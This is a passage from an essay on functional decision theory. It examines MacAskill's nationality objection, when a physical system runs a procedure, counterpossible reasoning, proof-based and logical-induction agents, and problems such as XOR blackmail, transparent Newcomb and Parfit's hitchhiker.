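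The book from the local shop is more or less Demski's fairy tale, so the two disagree about the same kind of case. A functional decision theorist will compare a Toronto where the book's readers one-box with a Toronto where they don't, rather than compare neighbours. This is the right comparison if the readers run her procedure, but having read the same book is weak evidence that they do. A fairy tale about greed might leave its readers with a vague dislike of taking both boxes. A Scot who notices the dislike and thinks about Newcomb's problem for an hour before deciding is no longer deciding by the fairy tale. Her choice correlates with those of people who would follow the same argument to its end, and most of the tale's readers will never hear that argument. The group who would follow it is probably much smaller than a tenth of Scotland. It may even be smaller than one Scot in a thousand,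 though one in a thousand would still be more than 5,000 people.

### Two calculators and a minus sign

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that "the same procedure" is not a clear notion. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same abroad as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and returns its negative, so it runs a different algorithm. If the foreigners write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

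MacAskill concludes that these are just two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how someone chooses to read their displays. The same would hold for an agent and the predictor's simulation of her. Whether she should one-box or two-box would depend on how someone reads the simulation's output, and nothing makes either reading the true one. He expects the same problem for any account that requires the algorithms only to be similar.

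One commenter agreed that FDT is indeterminate but thought the example didn't show it, because the calculators are plainly isomorphic. We can pair each display of one with a display of the other so that everything we can work out about the first carries over to the second. The same is true of a simulation that reports its choice in French. The agent can pair "one-box" with "une boîte" and consider what happens if she outputs the first and the simulation outputs the second. The commenter chose this pairing because it is the one relevant to the problem. The agent and her simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but those differences don't matter here because the money doesn't depend on them.

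This seems a good answer as far as predictors go. The agent doesn't decide what "une boîte" means, since the predictor put the million in the box on seeing those words. Fiona can draw her graph without choosing between MacAskill's two readings of the foreign calculator, because on either reading its display depends on the sum and she knows how. Similarly, a clerk who copied figures from a calculator and added a minus sign to each would still be copying from the calculator.

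Another defence is to test whether working out one result helps someone infer the other. A person who learns that the ordinary calculator shows 7336 can tell that the foreign one shows −7336, without knowing what the foreigners mean by it. The test is useful only when the result is hard enough to work out that a shortcut is worth having. This condition always holds for an agent's own procedure while she is deliberating, because she doesn't yet know what she will choose.

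Suppose an agent sits in a red room while her twin sits in a blue one, running the same program in a different notation. She may be able to prove that translating the program never changes its behaviour and that the colour of the room plays no part in the reasoning. If so, she can deduce "my twin cooperates" from "I cooperate" by logic alone. The restriction to logic matters because statistical inferences would bring back EDT's advice about the smoking lesion.

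Demski replies that FDT isn't the only view that needs facts about which computation a system is running. Many people hold that minds are computational, so that whether an animal suffers depends on what its brain computes and not on what the brain is made of. They can't hold this if there is no fact about what a physical system computes. Demski thinks he needs such facts anyway, both for questions about suffering and for reasoning about which of several observers he might be. He also expects that an agent could learn them. He suggests that a robot playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than to learn that the two run on separate computers.

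His first point shows that accepting MacAskill's doubt can require giving up other beliefs, but not that the doubt is mistaken. Someone who thinks that suffering depends on biology can accept it without giving up anything. The robot could also learn the wrong thing, since it would see perfect agreement over many rounds with any opponent that happened to match it.

### Does a rock run the procedure?

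MacAskill also raises a worse problem than the minus sign. Most accounts of physical computation say that a system runs an algorithm if some mapping takes its physical states to the algorithm's states. There may be many such mappings, so a system may run many algorithms at once. He imagines that some process in the US economy is isomorphic to the agent's decision algorithm. When she supposes that her procedure returned something else, she would then also have to suppose a different economy, which is obviously irrelevant to her choice between boxes.

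Hilary Putnam gave an extreme version of this worry in *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he argued against the view that having a mind consists in having the right functional organisation. Imagine a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B, changing every minute for four minutes. Over the same four minutes, a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings keep acting on it. Now let "A" stand for whatever states the rock was in during the first and third minutes, and "B" for its states during the second and fourth. Under this labelling the rock went through A, B, A, B, just as the machine did. The same method works for any finite sequence of states, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system runs every program of this simple type. If such a labelling were enough for running Fiona's procedure, every rock on Earth would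 be running it, and its output would be theirs as well as hers.

Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did. David Chalmers argued in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a system runs a program only if it would also have followed the program's rules if it had started in a different state or received a different input. He found this condition too weak on its own, because a rock containing a reliable clock and an adjustable dial could meet it for any program that takes no input. So he added a second condition, which uses the fact that a program's states usually have parts, such as the separate digits in a computer's memory. Each part must correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the program's rules require. On this account, every system still runs some computation, but very few run any given complicated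 one.

This rules out rocks, and probably the economy. A stretch of economic history might match the steps of Fiona's reasoning by chance, but the match would almost certainly fail if the boxes had held other payoffs. The inference test gives the same result. Nobody could work out which of a rock's states to label "one-box" without first knowing what Fiona chose, so she can't learn anything about her choice from the rock.

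However, Chalmers's conditions don't pick out a single procedure for each person. He accepts that one system can run several computations at once, as a brain surely does. In full detail, Fiona's procedure includes her memories and the way her attention wanders, and nobody else runs it. But if we describe her procedure as "take the option with the higher expected value", she shares it with Carl, who makes the opposite choice because he calculates expected value differently. The twin and the ten voters are easy cases because the level of detail at which the people match is part of the problem, but no one has specified that level for Scots. Demski grants that a satisfactory account of logical dependence must not include irrelevant things like the economy, and he considers this one of the main obstacles to finding one.

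Fiona can narrow the choice by ignoring details that make no difference to her answer, such as the colour of the room. But a fellow Scot will usually differ from her in some details that might make a difference, so the two of them will usually run similar procedures rather than the same one. She can't learn from a theory of which systems run which computations what a similar procedure would have returned if hers had returned something else.

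## Supposing that a fixed function gave another answer

When Fiona, the FDT agent, compares her options, she supposes that her decision procedure returns "one-box" and then that it returns "two-box". A mathematical function gives only one answer for a given input, and that answer is necessary, just as 6288 and 1048 necessarily add up to 7336. So one of her two suppositions is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions, though they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Some of their critics think there may be nothing for such an account to describe.

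### Counterpossibles

A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" part could not have been true. Kocurek's survey *Counterpossibles* gives the example "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger." Squaring the circle means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. This is impossible, though the philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed he had done it. The sentence still sounds false, because geometry has nothing to do with hunger.

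On the standard theory of conditionals, "if A had been the case, B would have been" is true when B holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the closest ones are those most like ours. The theory therefore makes every counterpossible, a conditional whose A is impossible, trivially true. For example, nobody squares the circle in any possible world, so there is no world where someone squares it and B fails. David Lewis accepted this result and thought one could say with a shrug that, if the impossible were so, anything you like would be true. One could also say that all counterpossibles are false, though Kocurek has found nobody in the literature who endorses this.

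If all counterpossibles are true, then the opaque box would have been empty if Fiona's procedure had returned "two-box", and it would also have been full. If they are all false, neither claim is true. In both cases FDT fails, because Fiona can't put a value on two-boxing.

Lewis's main opponents, the nonvacuists, hold that some counterpossibles are true and others false. In one of the survey's examples, which is close to Fiona's situation, a student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The sentence "If this program were to print 'Contradiction!', arithmetic would be consistent" sounds false. A fault could make the program print the word even if arithmetic were consistent, but we naturally assume that the machine works and imagine that the mathematics is different. Fiona does the same when she supposes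 a different output and expects a working predictor to have matched it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be impossible. Someone who doesn't know whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 (the twin prime conjecture) can still ask what would follow if the conjecture were false. Fiona is in a similar position while she is deliberating. But she still uses the supposition that her procedure returns "two-box" when she is nearly certain of her choice, because her reason for leaving the $1,000 is what would have happened if it had. By then she is like someone who has read a proof of a conjecture and still asks what would follow if it were false.

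### Using another function instead

Someone could decide in a different way, so Fiona might ask what would happen if she used another function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT in which the agent goes through a list of functions, estimates how well she would do with each, and copies the best. Her own function, d, does the searching and isn't on the list.

Suppose that f is a function on the list that always one-boxes. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has modelled d. If the agent supposes only that she uses f, the predictor's model of d and the contents of the box don't change. One-boxing then costs her $1,000, as it does for Carl, the CDT agent. To get the answer FDT's supporters want, she must also suppose that anyone predicting d would predict that it behaves like f. But d doesn't behave like f, so she is again supposing that a function returns something it can't.

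This shows that the variant fails if the predictor would have modelled d whatever function she used. But a predictor normally models d because it examines her and finds d. If she had used f since childhood, it would have found f, and no function would have had to return anything impossible.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 post based on his referee report on an earlier version of the paper, Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't use a supposition of this kind. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is true of some possible agents. He observes that they instead make their agent certain that she follows FDT, and keep this fixed whatever she supposes. He guesses that they have a reason but can't find it in the paper.

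### Schwarz's three objections

Schwarz's first objection comes from the way mathematicians use impossible suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept that if the supposition were true, whatever follows from it would be true as well, including the contradiction. If Fiona's suppositions work like this, Schwarz says, FDT is doomed, because anything at all follows from a mathematical falsehood. A logician needs only four steps:

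1. Fiona's procedure returns "one-box". This follows from the definition of the function and its input.
2. Suppose that it returns "two-box", and therefore doesn't return "one-box".
3. By step 1, either it returns "one-box" or the opaque box contains a round square, since an "or" statement is true if either half is.
4. By step 2, the first half is false. So the box contains a round square.

The same steps lead to the conclusion that the box is full and to the conclusion that it is empty. Fiona can avoid this contradiction only by giving up step 1, and whatever mathematics would let her prove it again, while she supposes step 2. Mathematicians doing a proof by contradiction give up nothing, because they want to reach the contradiction. Fiona has to discard some mathematics and keep the rest, and FDT doesn't include a rule for deciding what to discard.

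The second objection is that Fiona's revised probabilities are incoherent. Even while supposing a different output, she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. (If she doubted even that 0 and 1 are different, she could not rely on any of her calculations.) The axioms entail that her procedure returns "one-box", and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that entails it. So "one-box" should have probability 1, but her supposition gives it probability 0. An expected value calculated from such probabilities may be meaningless.

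Schwarz adds that this undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce applies to FDT as well as CDT. The theorem derives the rule of maximising expected utility from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, and it assumes that probabilities stay coherent under supposition.

The third objection is that FDT's supposition has no definite limits. We know fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently on a particular day, but a supposition about a function covers every time and place, and it isn't clear what else changes with it. For example, FDT might in fact return B for one problem and B′ for a second. If Fiona supposes that it returns A for the first, does it still return B′ for the second? If not, she may choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

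In the nationality case, this could change what Fiona should do. Suppose she faces the predictor who reads passports today and an ordinary Newcomb problem next month. If next month's output stays fixed when she supposes a different output today, two-boxing today gains her $1,000. If next month's output changes along with today's, two-boxing today also costs her $979,000 next month, so she should one-box and come out $978,000 ahead. Her choice today, when the prediction is based on a trait she can't control, would then depend on a later problem that has nothing to do with that trait.

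The FDT formula gives her a partial answer, because it lets the two outputs vary independently unless her graph links them. That seems right for a procedure that can tell the two predictors apart. But the answer again depends on the graph, and Schwarz asks how she is supposed to know what to put in it.

### A function that is merely similar

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog asks the same kind of question about other people's functions. If an agent's function had returned something else, what would the function of the agent's brother, or of an almost exact copy of the agent, have returned? These are different mathematical functions, and each necessarily returns the output it does. Bentham's Bulldog sees no fact that could settle what one of them would return in an impossible world where another returned something different.

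The objection applies to the ordinary Newcomb problem too. The predictor's model of Fiona is presumably not an exact copy of her procedure, even if it nearly always gives the same answer. Bentham's Bulldog therefore concludes that unless the simulation is exact, FDT gives no advice even in the problem it was designed for.

A calculator that rounds each number to the nearest hundred before adding illustrates the difficulty. For 6288 + 1048, it adds 6300 and 1000 and displays 7300. What would it display if 6288 + 1048 were 7436? One answer is 7400, because its answer is normally close to the exact one. Another is 7300, because the calculator never adds 6288 and 1048, and the sum of 6300 and 1000 is a separate fact that we weren't asked to change. Both answers seem reasonable, and the notion of a function gives no reason to prefer either.

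Someone who had done neither sum would choose 7400. If she heard that the exact total was 7436, she would expect the rough machine to display something close to it. Similarly, people who don't yet know what Fiona will do expect a good model of her to agree with her. But this expectation rests on correlation, and the example of the gene that inclines people to two-box showed that correlation doesn't distinguish a prediction of a choice from a sign that accompanies it.

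*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, written in reply to Bentham's Bulldog, sets counterpossibles aside and counts algorithms as equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. This works for a copy of the agent written in another programming language, but it helps less with a brother who agrees with her nine times out of ten, because she still needs to know whether this case is one of the nine.

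### Two readings of "the procedure I use"

Kocurek gives the most developed answer to these objections in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024). He favours CDT but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. He argues that most agents don't need counterpossibles to follow FDT, and that those that do have several theories to choose from.

His first point depends on an ambiguity that also appears in ordinary speech. Suppose that 38 wins a lottery and someone remarks that the winning number could have been odd. The number 38 could not have been odd, but another number could have won. Similarly, "the procedure I use" can mean the particular function the agent actually uses (the *de re* reading) or whichever function she uses in each possible world (the *de dicto* reading). "If the procedure I use had returned 'two-box'" describes something impossible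 on the *de re* reading, but on the *de dicto* reading it means only that she used a function that returns "two-box", which could have been true.

Kocurek argues that the second reading suits most people better, because few of us know which function describes how we decide. Asking what a particular function would have returned doesn't help someone who isn't sure that the function is hers. The second reading lets her include this uncertainty in her calculation, as she should.

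Kocurek's condition of Counterfactual Robustness makes the first reading necessary. It requires the agent to be certain that she would still be using her actual function, whichever output she supposes it to return. She then can't attribute a different output to a different function, so she has to suppose that the same function returned it. Under this condition and some modest assumptions, the two readings are equivalent.

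This strong condition violates what the survey calls the Strangeness of Impossibility, the principle that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. There are possible worlds where the agent uses another function and two-boxes, but she has to ignore them in favor of an impossible world where her own function returns two-boxing. Similarly, with the student's program, we ignore the possible worlds where the machine breaks down.

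Kocurek thinks a few people might meet the condition. Someone might learn her own procedure from years of therapy or a series of brain scans. A decision theorist might be so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow whatever it recommended. The condition is more plausible for artificial agents that can read their own source code, and the original aim was a theory for such agents. Fiona meets the condition by stipulation, which may be the reason Schwarz was looking for.

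### Making the impossible supposition coherent

For agents who do need the first reading, Kocurek has an answer to Schwarz's objection about probabilities. He thinks the objection confuses two meanings of "not", the one the agent uses in her own thinking and the one a theorist uses to describe her. An imagined scenario can be treated as a list of the sentences that hold in it. An impossible scenario may include both "the procedure returns 'one-box'" and "the procedure does not return 'one-box'". If the theorist gives both sentences probability 1, this seems to break the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

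But when the theorist states that rule, "not" means that a sentence is missing from the list. Every sentence is either on a given list or missing from it, so those two probabilities add up to 1, however strange the lists are. Fiona can therefore assign probabilities to impossible scenarios and calculate an ordinary average. If the box is full in 1% of the scenarios where her procedure returns "two-box" and empty in the rest, two-boxing is worth $11,000, as before.

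This seems to answer the charge that the calculation makes no sense. It doesn't explain why the box should be full in 1% of those scenarios rather than half. That depends on how Fiona chooses the scenarios. Kocurek lists three families of theory that are relevant to this.

The first adds impossible worlds to the standard account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* describes these as worlds that are not genuine possibilities. A counterpossible is true if its "then" part holds in the closest worlds, possible or not, where its "if" part holds. For Fiona, the question becomes which of two impossible worlds is closer. In one, her procedure and the predictor's copy both return "two-box". In the other, only her own act changes, and the copy still returns "one-box". FDT requires the first world to be closer, and its supporters would say that it is, because in the second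 world one function gives two answers to the same question. If the predictor used a merely similar function, neither world would have this defect.

Theories of the second kind extend causal models by adding nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares do essentially this when they give Fiona a node for her procedure's output. Philosophers' work on these theories shows that such models needn't be an eccentric invention of FDT's supporters, but it doesn't establish where the arrows should go.

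The third family, to which Kocurek has contributed, explains counterpossibles by changes in what words mean. His survey gives an example about Pluto, which astronomers stopped calling a planet in 2006. "If Pluto were a planet, dozens of other objects would be too" sounds true because we imagine a wider definition of "planet", under which many other objects would also count, rather than a larger Pluto. Kocurek suggests that we understand impossible suppositions in the same way, by looking for a reinterpretation of the words that makes the "if" part true and then checking whether the "then" part is true as well. People can do this without believing in impossible worlds.

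Fiona could, for example, reinterpret the name of her procedure so that it refers to a function that two-boxes. If the predictor's instructions use the same name, their meaning changes too, and so does the prediction. But she could also reinterpret the name only where it applies to her, which would leave the prediction unchanged. Kocurek admits that the range of reinterpretations is vast, that context determines which are reasonable, and that the problem in a sense remains.

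*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a post on a personal blog, points out that modelling an impossible supposition isn't that hard. The remaining difficulty is that FDT doesn't really specify what depends on what once we have made the change. Kocurek doubts that one ordering or graph works in every case, and suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial which orderings or graphs earn the most in typical problems. Such an agent would find that two-boxing always earns it an extra $1,000 from a predictor who reads passports, but loses it the million when a predictor has examined its current program. But it would have learned this by changing its program and seeing what happened, which fits the second reading better than the first.

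### Nationality on each reading

Kocurek doesn't discuss nationality, but his distinction can be applied to it. On the first reading, if the function that a Scottish agent actually uses had returned something else, she would still have been born where she was, because her birth didn't depend on anyone's computing that function. Any sensible theory of counterpossibles should imply that her nationality would be the same.

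On the second reading, she supposes that she used a different function, and people usually have some reason for deciding as they do. Perhaps she one-boxes because of how her parents brought her up in Glasgow, and if she had been a two-boxer, she might have grown up in Leeds. In the earlier illustration, 90% of Scots and 10% of the English one-box, and the predictor pays only Scots. If her supposition can also change her upbringing, two-boxing implies a 90% chance that she would have been English, and so is worth about $101,000. One-boxing leaves her Scottish and is worth $1,000,000.

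The unrestricted second reading gives a worse result than EDT. An EDT agent who has read her passport knows that the box is full and takes both boxes. On this reading, an agent who knows she is Scottish still one-boxes, because she thinks she would have been English if she had been the kind of person who two-boxes. To avoid this, she must hold the trait fixed when she supposes that her decision procedure gave another answer.

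Kocurek says that the second reading still recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem, because a decision algorithm neither causes nor explains the lesion. But the lesion might well help to explain the algorithm, so he is assuming that we may not reason backwards from the algorithm to the lesion. That assumption needs a justification, and ordinary English doesn't provide one. Schwarz, following the philosopher Terry Horgan, notes that people sometimes do reason backwards from a supposed act, and that with a very reliable predictor it can sound true that someone who took one box would get a million.

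She also can't keep the whole past fixed. The predictor examined her before she chose, so if nothing before her choice can change, the prediction can't change either, and she will two-box in Newcomb's problem as Carl does. The supposition has to change some things from before the examination but leave her childhood as it was.

Suppose that an agent draws a causal graph with a node for the function she uses, an arrow into it from her upbringing, and arrows out of it to her act and to any prediction based on examining her. When she intervenes on that node, everything downstream changes and her upbringing stays the same. The best justification for treating her upbringing as upstream is causal. Upbringing shapes how people decide, but changing how an adult decides doesn't change where she grew up. An experimenter could confirm this by persuading some Scots to two-box and checking whether records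 of where they grew up had changed. So on this reading the arrows out of her procedure can be tested, which is an advantage over arrows out of a mathematical function.

This justification also gives sensible results when she did choose the trait. If she took Scottish citizenship at forty because of how she weighs money against other things, her nationality depends on her decision procedure, and a different procedure might well have left her English.

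The drawback of the second reading is that supposing she used another function changes nothing about other people who use the function she actually has. The twin on the far side of the universe who came to reason as she does would still use it and still cooperate. In a Scotland where everyone runs her procedure, the other inhabitants would still one-box, and their choices decide what the predictor pays. She could include them only by supposing that whatever gave them all the procedure had been different, and that is upstream, where the bar applies.

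| Case | The same function returns another answer | She uses another function, with the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor who examined her | One-box | One-box, if she would already have had the other function by then |
| Predictor who reads passports | Two-box | Two-box |
| Twin who came to reason alike independently | Cooperate | Defect |
| Scotland where everyone runs her procedure | One-box | Two-box |

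The last two rows assume that she knows these people use her function. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares require all implementations of a function to have identical results even in imagined scenarios, and only the first reading meets this requirement. The commenter who answered MacAskill therefore doesn't need impossible suppositions to say that nationality lies outside a procedure's control, but does need them for the exception about a Scotland known for following FDT.

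### Searching for proofs

Some researchers have tried to make the first reading precise by building it into formal models of agents. In the proof-based models that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, the agent doesn't need a graph because she proves what depends on her output.

Suppose the agent is a computer program, A, and a second program, U, describes A's problem and calculates the winnings. A can read the code of both programs. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns this option, U returns that amount", and then returns the option with the largest amount.

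In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, U runs A once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and again to determine which boxes the agent takes. Both runs must give the same output, so A can prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000, and it one-boxes. In the nationality case, U reads the word "Scottish", fills the box and runs A only once. A can prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,001,000, so it two-boxes. These are the answers FDT's supporters want, and A reaches them without anyone having to draw an arrow in a graph.

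The trouble is that "if" in a proof is weaker than "if" in a decision. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Consider this statement about the Scottish agent:

If A returns "one-box", she gets $1,000,000, and if A returns "two-box", she gets $0.

Suppose that A looks for a proof of this statement first, and one-boxes if it finds one. If A can find a proof, the first half of the statement is true because her box is full, and the second half is true because A doesn't return "two-box". So the statement is true if it is provable, and the proof system can verify this reasoning. The logician Martin Löb showed that a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Given enough time, A will therefore find the proof, one-box, and lose $1,000 because of a claim about two-boxing that it never tests.

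In the usual version of this problem, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 proves that taking the $10 would be worth nothing, and so takes the $5. A commenter quoted with *$1000 USD prize circular dependency of counterfactuals* blames such results on using the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual one. This seems right, and it means that Schwarz's first objection matters in practice as well as in philosophy, because a program that lets anything follow from a false supposition can lose money.

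A known remedy for simple cases is to add a rule that A immediately returns any option it proves it won't return. A consistent proof system then can't prove in advance which option A will reject, so the argument from Löb's theorem fails. If A can always tell whether a statement is provable, it gets both of the examples above right.

In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange about FDT, Soares accepts that rejected options are impossible. He argues that the whole point of a procedure that compares options and returns the best is to make it contradictory for that procedure to return a worse one. On this view, deliberation produces the impossibility, so the impossibility can't be a reason not to deliberate. But an agent still has to compare the options before she has ruled any of them out, and in a way that doesn't depend on which statement she happens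 to prove first.

For most of the problems that matter here, proof-based models haven't shown what would follow if a fixed function gave another answer. A can't prove anything about today's box from the fact that a predictor is right 99% of the time. The cases of a brother and of a tenth of Scotland that once read the same fairy tale also give A nothing it can prove. These models also fail on the "Agent Simulates Predictor" problems that Demski raised.

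### Betting on one's own output

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market in which a statement's probability is the price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. The method sets the prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices failed to reflect an easily spotted pattern in mathematics, some trader could profit from it for ever, so the prices must come to reflect the pattern, often long before a proof is available.

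An agent who uses this method can be unsure what her own procedure will return. Suppose she gives "one-box" a 60% chance and "two-box" a 40% chance while deliberating. She can then ask how likely the box is to be full given each output, without supposing anything she knows to be impossible. If she has seen many similar predictions and 99% were right, she will get the familiar expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. She can also handle functions similar to her own, since she can learn how often they agree with hers.

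But these are conditional probabilities, and they have the faults of EDT. If she doesn't know her nationality, she will treat one-boxing as a sign of being Scottish and leave the $1,000 behind, as an EDT agent does. Logical induction improves her beliefs about mathematics, but it doesn't tell her which of them to hold fixed while she considers an option. She needs to know that to avoid treating her nationality as if it depended on her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for an evidential version of FDT that conditions on a procedure's output, but they say nobody has defined conditional probabilities that work when the procedure is known not to give that output.

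The method also has trouble with options the agent never takes. A bet on what happens if she two-boxes is called off when she one-boxes, so traders lose nothing by being wrong. The market can therefore keep predicting that two-boxing pays $0, and the agent will keep avoiding it. The proof-searching program failed in the same way, with proofs instead of prices. Researchers can have the agent occasionally try each option at random, but a predictor may respond differently to a random act than to a considered choice.

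As the agent computes for longer, the probability of the output she rejects falls towards zero, and she has less and less basis for estimating what would have followed from it. A commenter under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* mentions a 2023 draft by Martín Soto, who was interested in finding an imagined world with different logical facts that would stay stable however much computation went into examining it. The commenter thinks it's unclear what metaphysics would make sense of such a world. If there is no such world, an agent can use suppositions of this kind only until she has worked out what she will do.

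## Facts already seen or settled: termites, full boxes and one's own birth

People usually acquire a nationality before they can reason, and they can check it by opening a passport. According to FDT, this doesn't explain why a decision procedure can't control nationality, because a fact can be settled and visible and still depend on what the agent's procedure returns. The contents of a transparent box can be like this, as can the agent's own birth if her family is unusual enough.

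### A letter about termites

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a problem called XOR blackmail, which they take from Soares and Fallenstein. ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. In the letter, the predictor explains that it has written because either the house is sound and she is going to pay, or the house has termites and she isn't. The predictor never makes mistakes and sends the letter only if this is true, and the agent receives it.

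Eve, the EDT agent, pays because, given that the letter has come, paying would make her certain that the house is sound and refusing would make her certain that it is infested. The tickle defence, which might help her in the smoking lesion problem, doesn't help here because the correlation doesn't come from her desires. She will pay even if she knows her own mind perfectly and knows that she is about to pay.

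Fiona, the FDT agent, chooses what her decision procedure outputs if she receives the letter. Let p be the probability she assigned to termites before the letter arrived.

| Output on receiving the letter | House infested (probability p) | House sound (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

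Her expected losses are therefore

Loss(pay) = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Loss(refuse) = p × $1,000,000

Refusing saves (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $900 if termites are 10% likely. The cost of the termites is the same in both lines, because her procedure's output affects only whether a letter comes, not whether the house has termites.

Suppose 1,000 householders would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and a tenth of the houses in each group have termites. The 900 payers with sound houses get letters and pay $900,000 in total. The 100 refusers with termites also get letters, and pay nothing. Both groups have the same number of infested houses. Like nationality in MacAskill's case, infestation doesn't depend on what the householder would do. Anyone who looked only at the recipients would wrongly conclude that paying keeps termites away, because every recipient who pays has a sound house and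 every recipient who refuses has termites.

Carl, the CDT agent, also refuses to pay. He and Fiona both think the house would still have been infested if they had paid, but Carl thinks the letter would still have come and Fiona thinks it would not have. Even though she has already received the letter, she treats its arrival as depending on her output.

Yudkowsky and Soares leave the case of a fallible predictor to the reader. If the predictor is right about her response with probability a, refusing saves

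$1,000 × [(1 − p) × a + p × (1 − a)]

With a at 99% and p at 10%, this is $892 instead of $900.

### A full box in plain sight

Fiona's view of the letter doesn't make her act differently from Carl in the termite case, since he refuses too. A similar view does make her act differently in Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, where both boxes are transparent. The predictor, again right 99% of the time, puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Fiona sees that both boxes are full.

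Carl and Eve take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The predictor can foresee this, so they hardly ever see a full box.

As with the two passports, Fiona's graph has a separate node for each thing she might see, and she sets the node for seeing a full box. Let q be the chance that she would two-box if she saw an empty box.

| Output on seeing a full box | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected payoff |
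|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Box full, gets $1,000,000 | Box empty, gets q × $1,000 | $990,000 + $10q |
| Two-box | Box empty, gets q × $1,000 | Box full, gets $1,001,000 | $10,010 + $990q |

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".) One-boxing is ahead by at least $979,010 whatever the value of q. Still, q should be 1, because the predictor considered only her response to a full box, so she loses nothing by taking the $1,000 if she finds the box empty.

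The bottom row is strange because Fiona is considering whether to take both boxes while looking at a full one, but in 99% of the scenario she imagines, she is looking at an empty one and has no chance to perform that act. If the predictor were perfect, she would be judging the act entirely by situations in which nobody performs it. Schwarz objects that "if she were to do it" can't mean this, because in ordinary English it is trivially true that if she did something, she would do it. He recommended that Yudkowsky and Soares talk only about supposing the output, not the act. This is good advice, and their formula already supposes only the output.

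An agent is equally certain of what she sees when she looks at a full box and when she reads her passport. FDT treats the two cases differently because the predictor filled the box based on a prediction of what she would do on seeing it full, while nobody issued her passport based on such a prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares support one-boxing here with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she promises to pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Her life is worth $1,000,000 to her. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so Carl and Eve wouldn't pay. They therefore can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves them in the desert. Fiona would pay, so she can promise honestly and gets the ride.

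The two problems have the same structure, with the ride in place of the million. Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the framing is responsible, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. This may explain the difference, but it doesn't settle which intuition to give up. Someone might pay out of gratitude and still think that a person who cared only about money should refuse to pay.

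Dai, in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, finds such plans puzzling if there is only one real world and the agent cares only about it. By the time she reaches the cash machine, she knows strictly more about which world is real than she did in the desert, so it seems odd for a decision theory to let her less informed earlier self overrule her. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that knowing more also gives the later self different incentives, because someone already at the cash machine is better off not paying. Both remarks seem right. The hitchhiker at the cash machine does have better information, although one who would use it as a reason not to pay rarely survives to get there.

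An agent can accept FDT's arrows and still hold fixed whatever she has seen. She would one-box when the box is opaque and two-box when it is transparent. *Reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, the July 2026 post that proposed commitment theory, separates the question of how to work out what depends on a choice from the question of whether to choose as one would have committed to choose before seeing anything. Nationality raises only the first question, so an agent can two-box in MacAskill's case whatever she thinks about full boxes.

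### A threat that has already arrived

Yudkowsky and Soares test the same idea with a loss instead of a gain in a case about blackmail. A blackmailer knows a secret that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Carl and Eve pay because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, and this makes them worth blackmailing. Fiona refuses, even after she receives the demand.

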